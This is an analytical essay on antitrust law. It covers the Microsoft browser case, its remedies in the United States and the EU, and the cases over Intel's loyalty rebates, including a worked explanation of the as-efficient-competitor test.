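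Microsoft had exclusive deals with 14 of the 15 largest internet access providers in North America. It gave the leading providers a place on the Windows desktop, and in return they promoted only Internet Explorer and limited the share of their software that they shipped with Navigator, typically to 25%. AOL, which had a substantial share of subscribers, agreed to a limit of 15% and supplied another browser only when a customer asked. Microsoft said it wanted to keep developers focused on its APIs. The court found that this aim was lawful but did not justify the contracts, because it amounted to wanting to keep the monopoly.

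Microsoft's stronger legal argument was that contracts lawful under section 1 cannot be unlawful under section 2. The trial judge had rejected the separate section 1 charge of exclusive dealing because Netscape could still reach every user by mailing disks or offering downloads. The appeals court disagreed with Microsoft. The plaintiff must always prove how much of the market the contracts foreclosed, but a monopolist can violate section 2 even if that share is below the roughly 40% or 50% that section 1 usually requires.

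The judges gave little general reasoning for this beyond citing an article by the economist Dennis Carlton, but the facts of the case explain it. Microsoft only had to keep Navigator below the number of users at which developers would start writing for it, not drive it out of business. Suppose developers would write for a browser once it reached 60% of users, and Navigator would reach 70% if every channel were open (both figures are invented). If Microsoft signs contracts that close 30% of the market, Navigator wins 70% of the rest, which is only 49% of all users, and developers stay with Windows. Foreclosing 30% of the market would normally be too little to violate section 1, but here it would protect the whole monopoly.

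The court did not say how far below 40% a plaintiff could go. The case did not test the limit, because the 14 providers had a large majority of North American internet subscriptions.

### Websites, software makers and Apple

Microsoft also offered website operators inducements to promote its browser. The trial judge found too little evidence that these deals had substantially reduced Navigator's usage, so the D.C. Circuit reversed his finding of liability for them.

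Microsoft's deals with software makers violated section 2. From late 1997 Microsoft signed what it called First Wave agreements with dozens of developers. The developers got early versions of Windows and other technical help, and in return had to make Internet Explorer the default browser in their programs and use a Microsoft help format that worked only with it. Software makers were a fairly small channel for distributing browsers, but they reached millions of users, and they mattered more because Microsoft had already largely closed the two main channels. Microsoft offered no procompetitive reason for the exclusive terms.

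Apple was more vulnerable than any of these companies. Among Mac users who had an office suite, 90% used Microsoft's Mac Office. Apple's business was in steep decline in 1997, and the trial judge found that many developers and investors would have taken the end of Mac Office as a sign that Apple would fail. Microsoft staff discussed using Office "as a club." In June 1997 Gates, annoyed that Apple had made Netscape its standard browser, called Apple's chief executive to ask how they should announce the cancellation of Mac Office.

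Within a month the companies had an agreement. Microsoft promised to keep Mac Office up to date for at least five years. Apple made Internet Explorer the default browser, agreed to keep the icons of other browsers off the desktop of new Macs, and promised not to encourage users to switch. Microsoft said that these terms were only part of a wider deal, but the court considered this irrelevant. Macs were outside the market the judge had defined, but a browser attracted developers through its total number of users on all systems, so losing Mac users made Navigator less useful to developers as a way of reaching more than one kind of computer.

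### Java and the pressure on Intel

Java programs need a Java virtual machine, which translates them into instructions for the operating system. Microsoft wrote its own for Windows. It ran Java programs faster than Sun's did, but programs designed for one did not work with the other. The trial judge ruled against Microsoft over this incompatibility. The D.C. Circuit reversed that ruling, because a monopolist may develop an incompatible product and the speed of this one was a real advantage.

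The First Wave agreements also required developers to make Microsoft's version of Java the default in their software, and the court held those terms unlawful for the same reasons as the browser terms. Microsoft also misled developers by publicly assuring them that it supported Java on all systems, when its programming tools contained extra commands that only its own version of Java could carry out properly. Some developers who had chosen Java so that their programs would run anywhere ended up with programs that ran only on Windows. In an internal email, Microsoft employees hoped that developers would write Windows-only programs "without ever realizing" it. Microsoft could lawfully make its tools incompatible, but the deception was unlawful, and the company offered no defence of it.

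Microsoft's pressure on Intel is the part of the case closest to later complaints about chip makers, though here the chip maker was the target. In 1995 Intel was developing a fast Java virtual machine that followed Sun's standards. Gates told Intel that August that its work with Sun and Netscape threatened cooperation between Intel and Microsoft. When Intel continued, Microsoft threatened to stop distributing Intel technologies with Windows. In 1997 AMD, Intel's rival, asked Microsoft to support its 3DX graphics technology, and Gates wrote that he would gladly refuse if Intel backed off from Java. Intel gave in that year.

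The court upheld the finding that Microsoft's messages to Intel, which Microsoft described as advice, were threats of retaliation and violated section 2, even though Intel was a large company and no formal contract with Microsoft forbade it to help Sun.

The trial judge had also held Microsoft liable for its "course of conduct" as a whole. The government argued in defense of this holding that a campaign of small acts can exclude a rival even if no single act does much harm. The appeals court did not rule on this argument. It reversed the holding because the judge had not identified any acts that were harmful only in combination.

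### Harm to a rival that is still emerging

The trial judge found insufficient evidence that Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to operating systems if Microsoft had left them alone. Microsoft argued that, given this finding, nobody had shown that its conduct preserved the Windows monopoly.

The D.C. Circuit held that the government, when seeking an injunction, did not have to prove directly that Microsoft's conduct had preserved its monopoly. A court could infer the connection if the conduct reasonably appeared "capable of making a significant contribution" to keeping the monopoly. The judges called this test "edentulous," meaning toothless. For emerging rivals, a court asks whether excluding such rivals is the kind of conduct that can help a monopolist keep its power, and whether these particular rivals could reasonably be considered threats at the time.

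The court answered yes to both questions. Microsoft's own lawyer had told the judges that a company founded in 1994, as Netscape was, could by the middle of 1995 be "clearly a potentially lethal competitor to Windows." The court also thought that a stricter test would encourage monopolists to attack rivals early, before they had proved themselves. Nobody can reconstruct how a young product would have developed, so a plaintiff who had to do so would nearly always lose.

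The uncertainty mattered more for the remedy. The court warned against breaking up a company without clearer evidence of lost competition, though it set aside the break-up order for other reasons, including the trial judge's failure to hold a hearing on the remedy.

### Why the attempt charge failed

To prove attempted monopolization, a plaintiff must show anticompetitive conduct, a specific intent to monopolize, and a dangerous probability that the firm will succeed. The government argued that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers. It relied on much the same evidence as before, including an offer to Netscape to divide the market.

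But a firm can only monopolize a market that has boundaries and barriers to entry, and the government had established neither for browsers. It never defined exactly what a browser was or explained why other programs for viewing internet content were not substitutes. To show barriers, it cited studies finding that people were reluctant to switch browsers, but the judges found that, on the evidence, they were no more reluctant to do so than to change brands of breakfast cereal. The judges reversed the finding and did not let the government try again to prove it.

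This fits with the ruling on the Windows monopoly, because Microsoft could use browser share to protect Windows even if it could never have charged a monopoly price for a browser.

### Tying and platform software

The trial judge had held that Microsoft tied its browser to Windows and that the tie was illegal per se. Microsoft replied that Windows and Internet Explorer were one product. Applying the test from the 1984 hospital case, the judge had asked whether customers wanted browsers separately, and many did. Companies, for example, often wanted the same browser on all their machines, whatever the operating system. He had also looked at the other major operating system makers, which all included a browser but either sold a version without it or let people leave it out or uninstall it.

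The D.C. Circuit thought this backward-looking test could mislead a court about new products. The first carmaker to build in a starter motor would have found a healthy separate market for starter motors. Under the per se rule, a court might have condemned the carmaker for tying before anyone could see that built-in starters were better. The rule of reason would have given the carmaker a chance to prove the benefit.

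The court had other reasons for caution. In the Supreme Court's earlier tying cases, including the one about IBM's punched cards, the seller had tied the products by contract rather than physically combining them. Makers of operating systems with no market power also bundled browsers, which they would have been unlikely to do unless it was efficient. And if every copy of Windows contained the browser's APIs, developers could rely on them without shipping the same code with each program. The judges doubted how far this last point helped Microsoft, because it might justify including the code but was a much weaker reason for stopping people from removing the browser.

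The judges also gave an example from IBM's history. In 1956 IBM sold disk drives with the disks built in. Customers soon needed more storage than one set of disks could hold, so IBM made the disks removable, and other firms began to sell them. When disks with enough capacity arrived, IBM sealed them into the drive again. A manufacturer of removable disks sued over the tie and lost, because customers now wanted all their data available at once. The judges feared that a court applying the per se rule strictly would have overlooked that benefit.

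For these reasons the appeals court sent the tying charge back for trial under the rule of reason. It limited this exception to the per se rule to cases where a seller ties complementary software functions to software that mainly serves as a platform for other companies' applications. It declined to extend the exception to all software, let alone to hardware. The hardware cases it reviewed included decisions that had allowed IBM to build memory and disk controllers into its machines, but also a 1984 ruling by another appeals court that Data General had committed a per se violation by selling its operating system only with its own processors.

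The government could have retried the tying charge, but it would have had to prove harm to competition in browsers, since harm in operating systems was covered by the other charge. Because the government had failed to define a browser market or show barriers to entry the first time, the court barred it from using any theory that depended on a precise definition or on barriers other than the tie itself. The government would also have had to deal with conflicting evidence on whether Microsoft charged extra for the browser.

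On 6 September 2001 the government dropped the tying charge. According to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Informs Microsoft of Plans for Further Proceedings* (2001), more litigation over tying would only have delayed relief for consumers. This was a sensible trade because the appeals court had already held under section 2 that Microsoft could not stop OEMs from removing access to the browser or exclude the browser from the Add/Remove Programs tool, the two practices the government had attacked most strongly as tying. But dropping the charge meant that the court's new approach to platform software was never tested at trial in this case, and the legality of the Windows tie under section 1 remained undecided.

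### The argument over causation

The opinion's influence has grown since. Hylton (2015), in *Microsoft after Fifteen Years*, expected its influence on antitrust enforcement to keep growing, both in the United States and in other countries. Scholars' main objection is to its lenient causation test, which a trial judge used in 2024 in finding that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search.

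The *Brief of Law & Economics Scholars to the D.C. Circuit* criticises that use of the test. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), a research group, filed the brief in Google's appeal in May 2026. The scholars argue that the test was a narrow exception for a rival like Netscape, whose future nobody could know. They say that any distribution agreement with a leading firm is capable of helping that firm stay ahead, so a test of mere capability cannot separate exclusion from ordinary success. When the rivals are established, the scholars want the plaintiff to compare what happened with what would probably have happened without the contracts.

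The scholars rely on *Rambus*, a 2008 decision by the same appeals court. The FTC had accused the technology company Rambus of deceiving an organisation that set industry standards, but lost because it had not shown that the organisation would have acted differently if it had known the truth. They also cite an article in which Koren Wong-Ervin and Douglas Ginsburg, one of the seven judges in the Microsoft appeal, pointed out that the court had spent 20 pages on the actual effects of each type of conduct.

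The American Antitrust Institute's *AAI Urges DC Circuit to Affirm Google's Liability but Strengthen Remedy* disputes Google's claim that the plaintiffs had to prove a rival would have won the default position on phones and browsers if Google had not paid for it. The institute argues that no decision of the Supreme Court or the appeals court requires such proof, that requiring it would contradict the Microsoft ruling, and that it would defeat the purpose of section 2.

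The wording of the 2001 opinion supports the institute's view that the test is not an exception. The judges wrote that courts may infer causation when the excluded rival is emerging "as well as when" it is established, so they did not invent the inference for Netscape. But the scholars are right that capability alone was never enough. The causation test applied only after the government had proved harm to competition at the first of the four steps, and Microsoft's deals with websites survived because the government had no such proof. That requirement also answers the scholars' fear that every contract with a leading firm would become illegal. It is still unclear how much evidence of harm a plaintiff needs at the first step when the rivals are well known and their prospects are easier to estimate. The Justice Department and Google have asked the appeals court to hear arguments in the search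 case as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

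## What the Microsoft remedies achieved, 2000 to 2013

In June 2000 Thomas Penfield Jackson, the judge who had tried the case, ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, one with Windows and the other with everything else, including Office and Internet Explorer. The government hoped that an independent Office company would write software for other operating systems, since it would no longer have a Windows monopoly to protect. Microsoft named 23 witnesses to dispute the plan, but Jackson refused to hear them because he thought only experience could show who was right.

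The D.C. Circuit set the order aside a year later for three reasons. First, Jackson had imposed the remedy without the required hearing of evidence on disputed facts, which included predictions about the effects of a split. Second, he had given only four paragraphs of reasons, none of which explained how a split would restore competition. Third, he had designed the order to cure three violations, only one of which survived the appeal.

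The judges also doubted that Microsoft would be easy to divide. Courts had mostly broken up companies that grew by merger, which often still have internal divisions that a court can separate. Microsoft said it had grown from within and had one sales organisation, one research organisation and one legal department, so a split might require creating a second of each.

Jackson had made things worse by giving reporters secret interviews, starting two months before he issued his findings of fact. They quoted him explaining the break-up with a story about a trainer who hits a mule with a plank to get its attention. CNNfn's *Court vacates MSFT ruling* (2001) reported that 20 pages of the appeals court's 125-page opinion dealt with his misconduct. The court kept his findings of fact but sent the remedy to a different judge.

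### The settlement of 2002

In September 2001 the Justice Department announced that it was dropping the tying charge and would no longer seek a break-up. Later that month the new judge, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, ordered the parties to negotiate, and by early November they had a settlement. Nine states joined it. A second group, led by California, held out for tougher terms, but after a 32-day hearing Kollar-Kotelly gave them a judgment much like the settlement.

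The public sent in 32,392 comments on the settlement. A judge reviewing an antitrust settlement usually has only untested allegations to compare it with, and defers heavily to the government. Here a court had already found violations, so the district court also checked the terms against those findings before approving them on 1 November 2002. Microsoft still admitted nothing. The final judgment of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia contained these main rules:

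- **Uniform terms.** The 20 OEMs that licensed the most copies of Windows got the same contract, at prices posted on a website that they and the government could read. Microsoft could still offer volume discounts and, on objective criteria, marketing discounts.
- **No retaliation.** Microsoft could not punish an OEM for selling rival software or for shipping PCs with a second operating system. It had to give a top-20 OEM written reasons and 30 days to fix a problem before ending its Windows licence, unless it had already sent that OEM two such notices.
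- **Freedom to install and display.** OEMs could put rival browsers, media players and other middleware on the desktop and in the Start menu, and could add their own internet access offers to the start-up sequence. OEMs and users could hide Microsoft's equivalents and choose other defaults.
- **No exclusive deals.** Microsoft could not pay OEMs, software makers or internet companies to use or promote its platform software exclusively. It could ask for a fixed percentage only if the partner could practicably do as much for a rival.
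- **Disclosure.** Microsoft had to publish the APIs that its own middleware used to call on Windows. It also had to license the communications protocols, or message formats, through which Windows PCs exchanged information with Microsoft's servers.

Published prices made the ban on retaliation easier to enforce, because Microsoft could no longer quietly charge one large PC maker more than another. But the ban still allowed Microsoft to reward PC makers in proportion to how much they promoted its products, and a PC maker with thin margins might experience losing such a reward as punishment.

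The display rules reversed most of the licence terms that the appeals court had condemned. They did less about the mixing of browser and operating system code. Hiding Internet Explorer removed its icon and menu entries but left its code on the machine, so developers could still count on every Windows PC having Microsoft's APIs, while only some had a rival's.

The protocol rule went beyond the violations, since no US court had found that Microsoft broke the law in the server market. Office PCs relied on servers to store files, run printers and check passwords. Servers also ran a growing number of programs, and Kollar-Kotelly thought these programs might weaken Windows, as Navigator had once threatened to, if rival servers worked properly with Windows PCs.

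A technical committee of three software experts monitored Microsoft's compliance. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid the committee's costs, gave it an office at its headquarters and opened its source code to it. The members could investigate complaints but could not speak in public, and the plaintiffs could not use their findings as evidence in court.

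The judgment was to last five years, half the Justice Department's usual minimum, because the computer industry changed so fast.

### The protocol documents

Everyone involved expected Microsoft to have the protocol documents ready by February 2003. In May 2006 Microsoft conceded that what it had produced "wasn't really meeting anyone's needs" and started again. By mid-2007, 29 companies had taken licences and 13 had shipped products, according to the California Group (2007), a group of six states and the District of Columbia. Nine of the 13 described their products as complements to Windows servers, though the licensing rule was supposed to encourage alternatives to them. Six companies had licensed the protocols for a general-purpose server, and three of those six never opened the documents.

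The licence also excluded the strongest remaining rivals, Linux and Samba (a program that lets other systems share files with Windows PCs). Both are open source, meaning that anyone may copy and change their code. Microsoft's terms required royalties and prohibited licensees from distributing source code, so neither project could accept them.

Kollar-Kotelly wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Executive Summary* (2008) that in practice Microsoft had "never complied" with the protocol rule, and that the delay was inexcusable. She made no formal finding of a violation, because the parties had negotiated a fix for each problem as it arose, and she praised Microsoft's cooperation. The states wanted all the rules to run until November 2012. She extended most of the rules in the states' judgments to November 2009, saying she did so to let them work alongside the protocol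 rule rather than to punish Microsoft. The protocol rule was later extended again with Microsoft's consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011) announced the federal judgment's expiry on 12 May 2011.

### The European decision of 2004

The European case began with the server problem in December 1998, when Sun complained to the European Commission that Microsoft would not supply the information Sun's servers needed to work with Windows PCs. The Commission later widened the case to include Microsoft's tying of Windows Media Player, which played music and video, to Windows. The European Commission's *Commission concludes on Microsoft investigation, imposes conduct remedies and a fine* (2004) summarises its decision that both practices abused Microsoft's dominant position. The Commission fined Microsoft €497.2 million and gave it 120 days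 to disclose the server interfaces and 90 days to offer a version of Windows without the player.

The Commission's objection to the tie resembled the US theory about browsers. Because every Windows PC had Microsoft's player, music and film companies had less reason to prepare files for other players, and Microsoft might come to dominate the market permanently. The remedy was meant to let PC makers choose the player their customers wanted.

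Microsoft released Windows XP N, the version without Windows Media Player, in June 2005 at the same price as full Windows. That October, Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows XP N Stands for No Sales* (2005) reported that no PC maker had adopted it. When asked about shops, Microsoft's UK head said, "I'd be very surprised if we've sold any." Fujitsu Siemens had offered to install it on request, but Neowin's *Still 'no demand' for media-player-free Windows* reported that no customer had asked for it.

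Windows XP N was the version without Microsoft's media player. The Commission had forbidden Microsoft to make it less attractive through its terms, but had not required it to be cheaper. Analysts quoted in eWeek's *European Vendors Ignore Windows XP N* saw no reason for a PC maker to ship a product that did less for the same money. A PC maker that preferred RealPlayer, the main rival, could add it to full Windows. The remedy could have worked only if many buyers had chosen XP N, because the harm the Commission had identified came from Microsoft's player being on every machine.

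In 2007 the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, upheld nearly all of the Commission's decision, and EDRi quoted its statement that the fine would stay the same. The court annulled only the appointment of a monitoring trustee. The Commission had wanted the trustee to have its own access to Microsoft's staff and source code, at Microsoft's expense, but had no power to order this, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Court of First Instance*. The US technical committee had much the same powers, but Microsoft had agreed to it.

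Disclosure was as slow in Europe as in the United States, but the Commission fined Microsoft for the delay. It imposed €280.5 million in 2006 for incomplete documents and another €899 million in 2008 because Microsoft had charged unreasonable prices for the documents. Linux Pro Magazine's *Commission Fines Microsoft 899 m Euros* reported the competition commissioner's remark that Microsoft was the first company in 50 years of EU competition policy to ignore the Commission's sanctions. The EU's General Court reduced the second penalty to €860 million in 2012, which still left the two penalties together at more than twice the original fine.

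### The browser choice screen

The Commission handled the tying of Internet Explorer to Windows differently. In December 2009 it accepted a binding promise from Microsoft and closed its investigation without deciding whether the tie was illegal. It ended its investigation of Teams in a similar way in 2025, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft resolves European Union probe into Teams* (2025).

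For five years, Microsoft had to show European Windows users a screen that offered a choice of browsers. The screen first appeared in March 2010, for people whose default was Internet Explorer. The stripped version of Windows had depended on PC makers giving up a feature, but the choice screen went directly to users without requiring them to give up anything. Users had downloaded 84 million browsers through it by November 2010, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2013). This figure shows that people used the screen, but some would have switched anyway, and others may have downloaded several browsers or gone back to Internet Explorer.

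Microsoft then left the browser choice screen out of an update to Windows 7. About 15 million users did not see it between May 2011 and July 2012, and Microsoft admitted the failure. In March 2013 the Commission fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine against a company for breaking such a promise. No technical committee monitored this remedy, and it took 14 months for anyone to establish that the screen was missing.

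### Did the case make room for Google?

By 2007 the American plaintiffs disagreed about what their judgment against Microsoft had achieved. The California Group said the judgment had done almost nothing for competition, and cited Microsoft's worldwide market shares.

| Microsoft's share | 2000 | 2002 | 2004 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems for Intel-compatible PCs | 96% | 97% | 97% | 92% |
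| Server operating systems | 44% | 55% | 70% | 73% |
| Browser use | no figure | 96% | 93% | 85% |

The fall to 92% in the first row came from Apple's switch to Intel chips, which brought the Mac into the market the court had defined. The server figures overstate Microsoft's position because they leave out the free copies of Linux that many web companies ran. Even so, Microsoft gained most in the market that the protocol rule was supposed to open.

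Firefox's growth is weak evidence that the remedies helped rival browsers. The free browser from Mozilla had about 15% of use by June 2007, but no major OEM had installed it on new PCs. Users were downloading it themselves, as Netscape's users had been left to do. Internet Explorer was already on every machine, and a second browser still meant more support calls for OEMs, as it had in the 1990s. In 2005 a Justice Department lawyer told Kollar-Kotelly that Internet Explorer's share had slipped, but added, "I wouldn't want to credit the final judgment."

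The U.S. Department of Justice was more positive two years later. In the *Review of the Final Judgments* (2007), the department and five states argued that market share was the wrong measure. No court had found that Microsoft acquired its monopoly illegally, so the judgment aimed only to give new middleware a fair chance. The review cited Firefox, Apple's iTunes, web-based email and the video software Flash, all of which worked on more than one operating system, and Dell's decision to sell PCs with Linux. Microsoft (2007) also argued that the judgment was never designed to reduce the company's market share.

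This is a fair reading of the law, but it makes it hard to call the remedy a failure. Even if no rival product succeeds, the judgment can be said to have given rivals the opportunity. The California Group quoted the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp, who wrote that by the time each Microsoft case produced a cure, "the victim was already dead." The group also conceded in its own report that no product since Navigator and Java had threatened Windows to the same degree, so there was little for the rules to protect.

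In 2011 the Justice Department credited the judgment with helping to create the conditions for cloud computing and mobile devices. Many people say it also helped Google. Most of Google's early users reached it through Internet Explorer on Windows, so Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or threatened PC makers that installed Google's software. The judgment prohibited such threats where that software competed with Microsoft's platform software.

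It clearly helped in one case. Windows Vista, released to consumers in 2007, had a built-in tool for searching the files on a PC, and Google made a competing one. The plaintiffs got Microsoft to change how Vista presented its tool, although the California Group admitted that the judgment's wording was ambiguous on this point. Google cared enough to seek a role in the proceedings, and a list of filings in Microsoft's *U.S. Antitrust Case* shows that the court let it take part in September 2007. But Google's tool was a minor product, and the company dropped it in 2011.

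The judgment did much less for the products that made Google powerful. Its definition of middleware covered software running on Windows, not search websites. Its definition of a personal computer excluded telephones, so Microsoft was largely free to compete in phones as it liked, but it still lost that market to Apple and Google. By May 2011 Internet Explorer's share had fallen to 55%, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Decade of Antitrust Scrutiny Ends for Microsoft* (2011). The display rules may have helped rival browsers a little by protecting OEMs that promoted them, and Sony began installing Google's Chrome on its PCs in 2009. But Firefox had become Internet Explorer's main rival by 2007 without that kind of help.

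The better argument for the claim is that the case made Microsoft cautious, whatever the individual rules achieved. Microsoft said in 2011 that the experience had "changed us." Bill Gates said in 2019 that the lawsuit had distracted him and that, without it, Microsoft would have won the market for phone software. Gates has an obvious interest in that explanation, and remedies aren't meant to work by distracting executives. The California Group's evidence is more useful because it went against the group's own argument. The group knew of no direct breach of the bans on retaliation and exclusive deals, and thought that the plaintiffs' scrutiny may well have restrained Microsoft. But it also said that Microsoft had abandoned most of the forbidden practices after the government challenged them at trial, before there was a judgment. If the case did protect Google, the lawsuit and the threat of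 another one probably mattered more than the settlement.

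## Chip makers' pressure on computer and phone makers, 2000 to 2025

Most PC makers bought their processors from Intel. Windows ran mainly on x86 processors, a type Intel had designed. By 2000 almost every other x86 manufacturer had left the market or become insignificant, leaving AMD as Intel's only serious rival. The European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 13 May 2009* (2009) puts Intel's worldwide share at around 70% or more from 1997 to 2007. A newcomer would have needed patents, years of research and very expensive factories, and PC makers could not do without Intel's brand.

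AMD complained to the Commission in October 2000 and added new allegations in 2003. It also launched Opteron, a server processor, in 2003. An Intel employee wrote in a 2004 email that Opteron was a "real threat" and beat Intel's own chip in workstation tests. Dell, which bought processors only from Intel, complained to Intel in October 2004 about selling "slower, hotter products that cost more across the board."

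In May 2009 the European Commission decided that Intel had abused its dominant position by giving customers loyalty rebates and by paying some of them to delay or restrict computers with AMD processors. It fined Intel €1.06 billion, then its largest fine on a single company.

### Rebates for loyalty

The Commission found that four OEMs received loyalty rebates. Intel made similar payments to Media-Saturn, Europe's largest PC retailer.

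| Customer | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Dell | December 2002 to December 2005 | All processors from Intel |
| HP | November 2002 to May 2005 | At least 95% of processors for business desktops |
| NEC | October 2002 to November 2005 | At least 80% of processors for desktops and notebooks |
| Lenovo | 2007 | All processors for notebooks |
| Media-Saturn | October 2002 to December 2007 | Sell only PCs with Intel processors |

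Few of these conditions were in writing. Dell told the European Commission that it had no written agreement on its rebate, only "constant oral negotiations." HP had a contract, but Intel's managers stated the 95% condition in meetings. Media-Saturn's contract described the deal as non-exclusive, but the retailer recalled Intel's representatives saying that their legal department had asked for that wording and that the relationship would continue as before.

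An OEM also could not tell exactly how much buying from AMD would cost it. It expected to lose far more than the rebate on the chips it switched, and Intel might give that money to a competing OEM. In February 2004 a Dell executive predicted that if Dell bought from AMD, it would get no rebate for at least a quarter and would then have to fight to keep even half. Dell and HP mattered most to AMD because companies were more willing to trust a new processor once either of them sold it.

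Intel called the Commission's account of the evidence one-sided. It argued that its rebates merely matched AMD's prices and made production and marketing cheaper, and that AMD had grown throughout the period. The Commission replied that these were reasons to give discounts, which it did not object to, but did not explain why Intel attached conditions to them.

The size of the rebates Intel paid Dell became public in July 2010, when the SEC, the US securities regulator, accused Dell of hiding them from shareholders. The SEC alleged that the payments had grown from about 10% of Dell's operating income in the 2003 financial year to 38% in 2006, and had peaked at 76% in the first quarter of the 2007 financial year, which ended in May 2006. It said Dell would have missed analysts' earnings forecasts in every quarter of the period in question without the money.

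CNNMoney's *What the Dell settlement means for Intel* (2010) cites SEC evidence that in June 2005 Dell's chief executive asked Intel's chief executive for another $10 million to $20 million as a favour. By the end of the quarter, Intel had raised its lump-sum payment from $81 million to $119 million. This brought its total payments for the quarter to $432 million, or 37% of Dell's operating income.

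These figures show how heavily Dell depended on Intel, but not how much of the money Intel paid for exclusivity, since a customer of Dell's size would have received a large discount anyway. The quarter with the 76% figure also came after December 2005, when the exclusivity condition that the Commission found ended. Dell announced in May 2006 that it would start using AMD processors. The regulator alleged that Intel then cut its payments, and that the cut equalled about 75% of the fall in Dell's operating income in the following quarter.

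Dell paid $100 million to settle the fraud charges (Goldman, 2010) and neither admitted nor denied the allegations (Dell, 2010). The case concerned disclosure to investors, so it did not establish that either company had broken antitrust law.

### Payments to hold back AMD machines

HP's agreement with Intel let it buy up to 5% of its business desktop processors from AMD, but Intel's payments also depended on how HP sold its AMD desktops. HP had to steer them away from large companies, sell them directly rather than through distributors, and delay the first one's European launch by six months. In September 2004 an HP executive warned colleagues not to use distributors in any country, because Intel would find out and stop its monthly payments.

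Intel also paid Acer to postpone an AMD-based notebook from September 2003 to January 2004, and Lenovo to postpone its AMD-based notebooks from June 2006 to the end of that year. The Commission called all these arrangements "naked restrictions". Each kept some or all of a computer maker's customers from buying a product the company had planned to sell, and the Commission found no efficiency or other legitimate reason for any of them.

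### AMD's settlement and the FTC order

AMD had also sued Intel in a US federal court in 2005. The companies settled in November 2009, before trial. Intel paid AMD $1.25 billion, and the two renewed their patent licences for five years. Intel admitted no wrongdoing but promised not to pay customers to buy only from Intel or to delay AMD products.

A month later, the FTC brought its own case under section 5 of the FTC Act. According to the FTC's *Intel Corporation, In the Matter of*, the complaint alleged that Intel had unlawfully maintained its processor monopoly and was seeking a second one in graphics chips. Besides exclusive deals, the FTC accused Intel of what Crowell & Moring's *FTC Settles Charges That Intel Violated Section 5 of the FTC Act* calls "predatory engineering". For example, the FTC alleged that Intel had designed the compiler it sold, which translates programmers' code into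 processor instructions, to produce slower programs for AMD's chips.

The allegations about graphics chips resembled the Microsoft case. By 2009 programmers were using Nvidia's graphics chips for heavy computing unrelated to images. The FTC thought this could reduce customers' need for fast Intel processors, much as Navigator could have reduced their need for Windows. But a graphics card has to exchange data with the processor, and Intel controlled the connection.

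Intel settled in August 2010, again without admitting a violation, and the order became final that November. The FTC (2010) announced these main terms:

- Intel could not reward computer makers for buying only its chips or for refusing a rival's, or withhold benefits from those that bought elsewhere.
- For at least six years it had to keep PCI Express, the interface through which graphics cards connect to the processor, and could not use it to limit their performance.
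- It had to change its patent agreements with AMD, Nvidia and Via, a small x86 manufacturer, so that each could merge or form a joint venture without the threat of a patent suit from Intel.
- It had to offer Via another five years on its x86 licence, which would otherwise have run out in 2013.

Under the PCI Express term, Intel could still make a design change that slowed graphics chips if it had a valid technical reason and could prove that the change made its own processors faster, according to AnandTech's *Intel Settles With the FTC*. eWeek's *FTC Modifies Intel Antitrust Settlement* reported that the FTC also let Intel sell one chip, Oak Trail, without PCI Express until June 2013, because Intel had begun making it before the settlement.

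The graphics terms protected Nvidia most, because AMD made its own processors as well as graphics chips. In January 2011, Intel separately agreed to pay Nvidia $1.5 billion to settle their patent dispute and license Nvidia's technology. It is hard to know how much difference the PCI Express term made, since Intel's own customers wanted PCs that worked well with graphics cards. But the term protected that connection during the years when researchers began training large neural networks on Nvidia's cards. Nvidia now faces allegations that it pressures customers who buy from rivals.

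### How the as-efficient-competitor test works

The American cases ended in settlements, but Intel fought the European fine for 15 years. Most of the dispute concerned the as-efficient-competitor test, which is used to judge whether an equally efficient rival could have matched Intel's rebates.

Suppose a computer maker needs 100 chips, and the dominant firm's list price is 100 each. The computer maker has to buy 70 of them from the dominant firm, because that many of its customers insist on the brand. It could buy the other 30 elsewhere, so lawyers would call 30% the contestable share. The dominant firm offers 10% off everything if it gets the whole order. The test then has four steps:

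1. If the computer maker buys all 100 chips from the dominant firm, it pays 100 × 90 = 9,000.
2. If it buys only the 70, it loses the discount and pays 70 × 100 = 7,000.
3. The difference is 2,000, so a rival can charge at most 2,000 ÷ 30 = 66.67 for each of the other chips. At any higher price the computer maker would be better off staying loyal.
4. If it costs an efficient rival 70 to make a chip, it would lose 3.33 on each one at that price, so the rebate shuts it out. At a cost of 60 it could match the offer and make a profit.

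The dominant firm still sells every chip for 90. If its cost is also 70, it makes a profit of 20 on each, so its price would pass a simple comparison with cost. Its discount totals 1,000, or 10 on each of 100 chips. The rival has to make up that 1,000 on only 30 chips, so it must cut the price of each by 33.33.

In general, the most the rival can charge is the list price × (1 − discount ÷ contestable share). With the same 10% discount and a cost of 70, a small change in the contestable share can change whether the rival covers its cost.

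| Chips the computer maker could buy elsewhere | Rival's highest price | Result for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50.00 | Shut out |
| 30 | 66.67 | Shut out |
| 34 | 70.59 | Can compete |
| 50 | 80.00 | Can compete |

The result also depends on how much of the discount the computer maker would lose. If the dominant firm still gave 5% off the 70 chips, the computer maker would pay 6,650 for them, and the rival could charge up to 78.33 per chip.

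In the Intel case, the Commission had to estimate both figures for each customer. It looked at how much business an OEM could move within a year at most, and it measured Intel's cost as the amount Intel would have saved by not making the extra chips. The rival in the calculation was hypothetical, so AMD's actual costs did not matter. The Commission concluded that a rival as efficient as Intel would have had to sell below cost.

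Defenders of the test say a dominant firm can apply it in advance because it knows its own costs. Critics reply that a less efficient rival can still push prices down, and that a newcomer may have higher costs because the rebates have kept it small.

### How the rebate decision failed

The Commission had not thought it needed the test. It relied on the Court of Justice's 1979 ruling in a case about the vitamin maker Hoffmann-La Roche, which held that a dominant firm abuses its position by giving rebates for loyalty. It presented its calculations as extra support. The General Court accepted this in 2014 and dismissed Intel's challenge without deciding whether the calculations were right.

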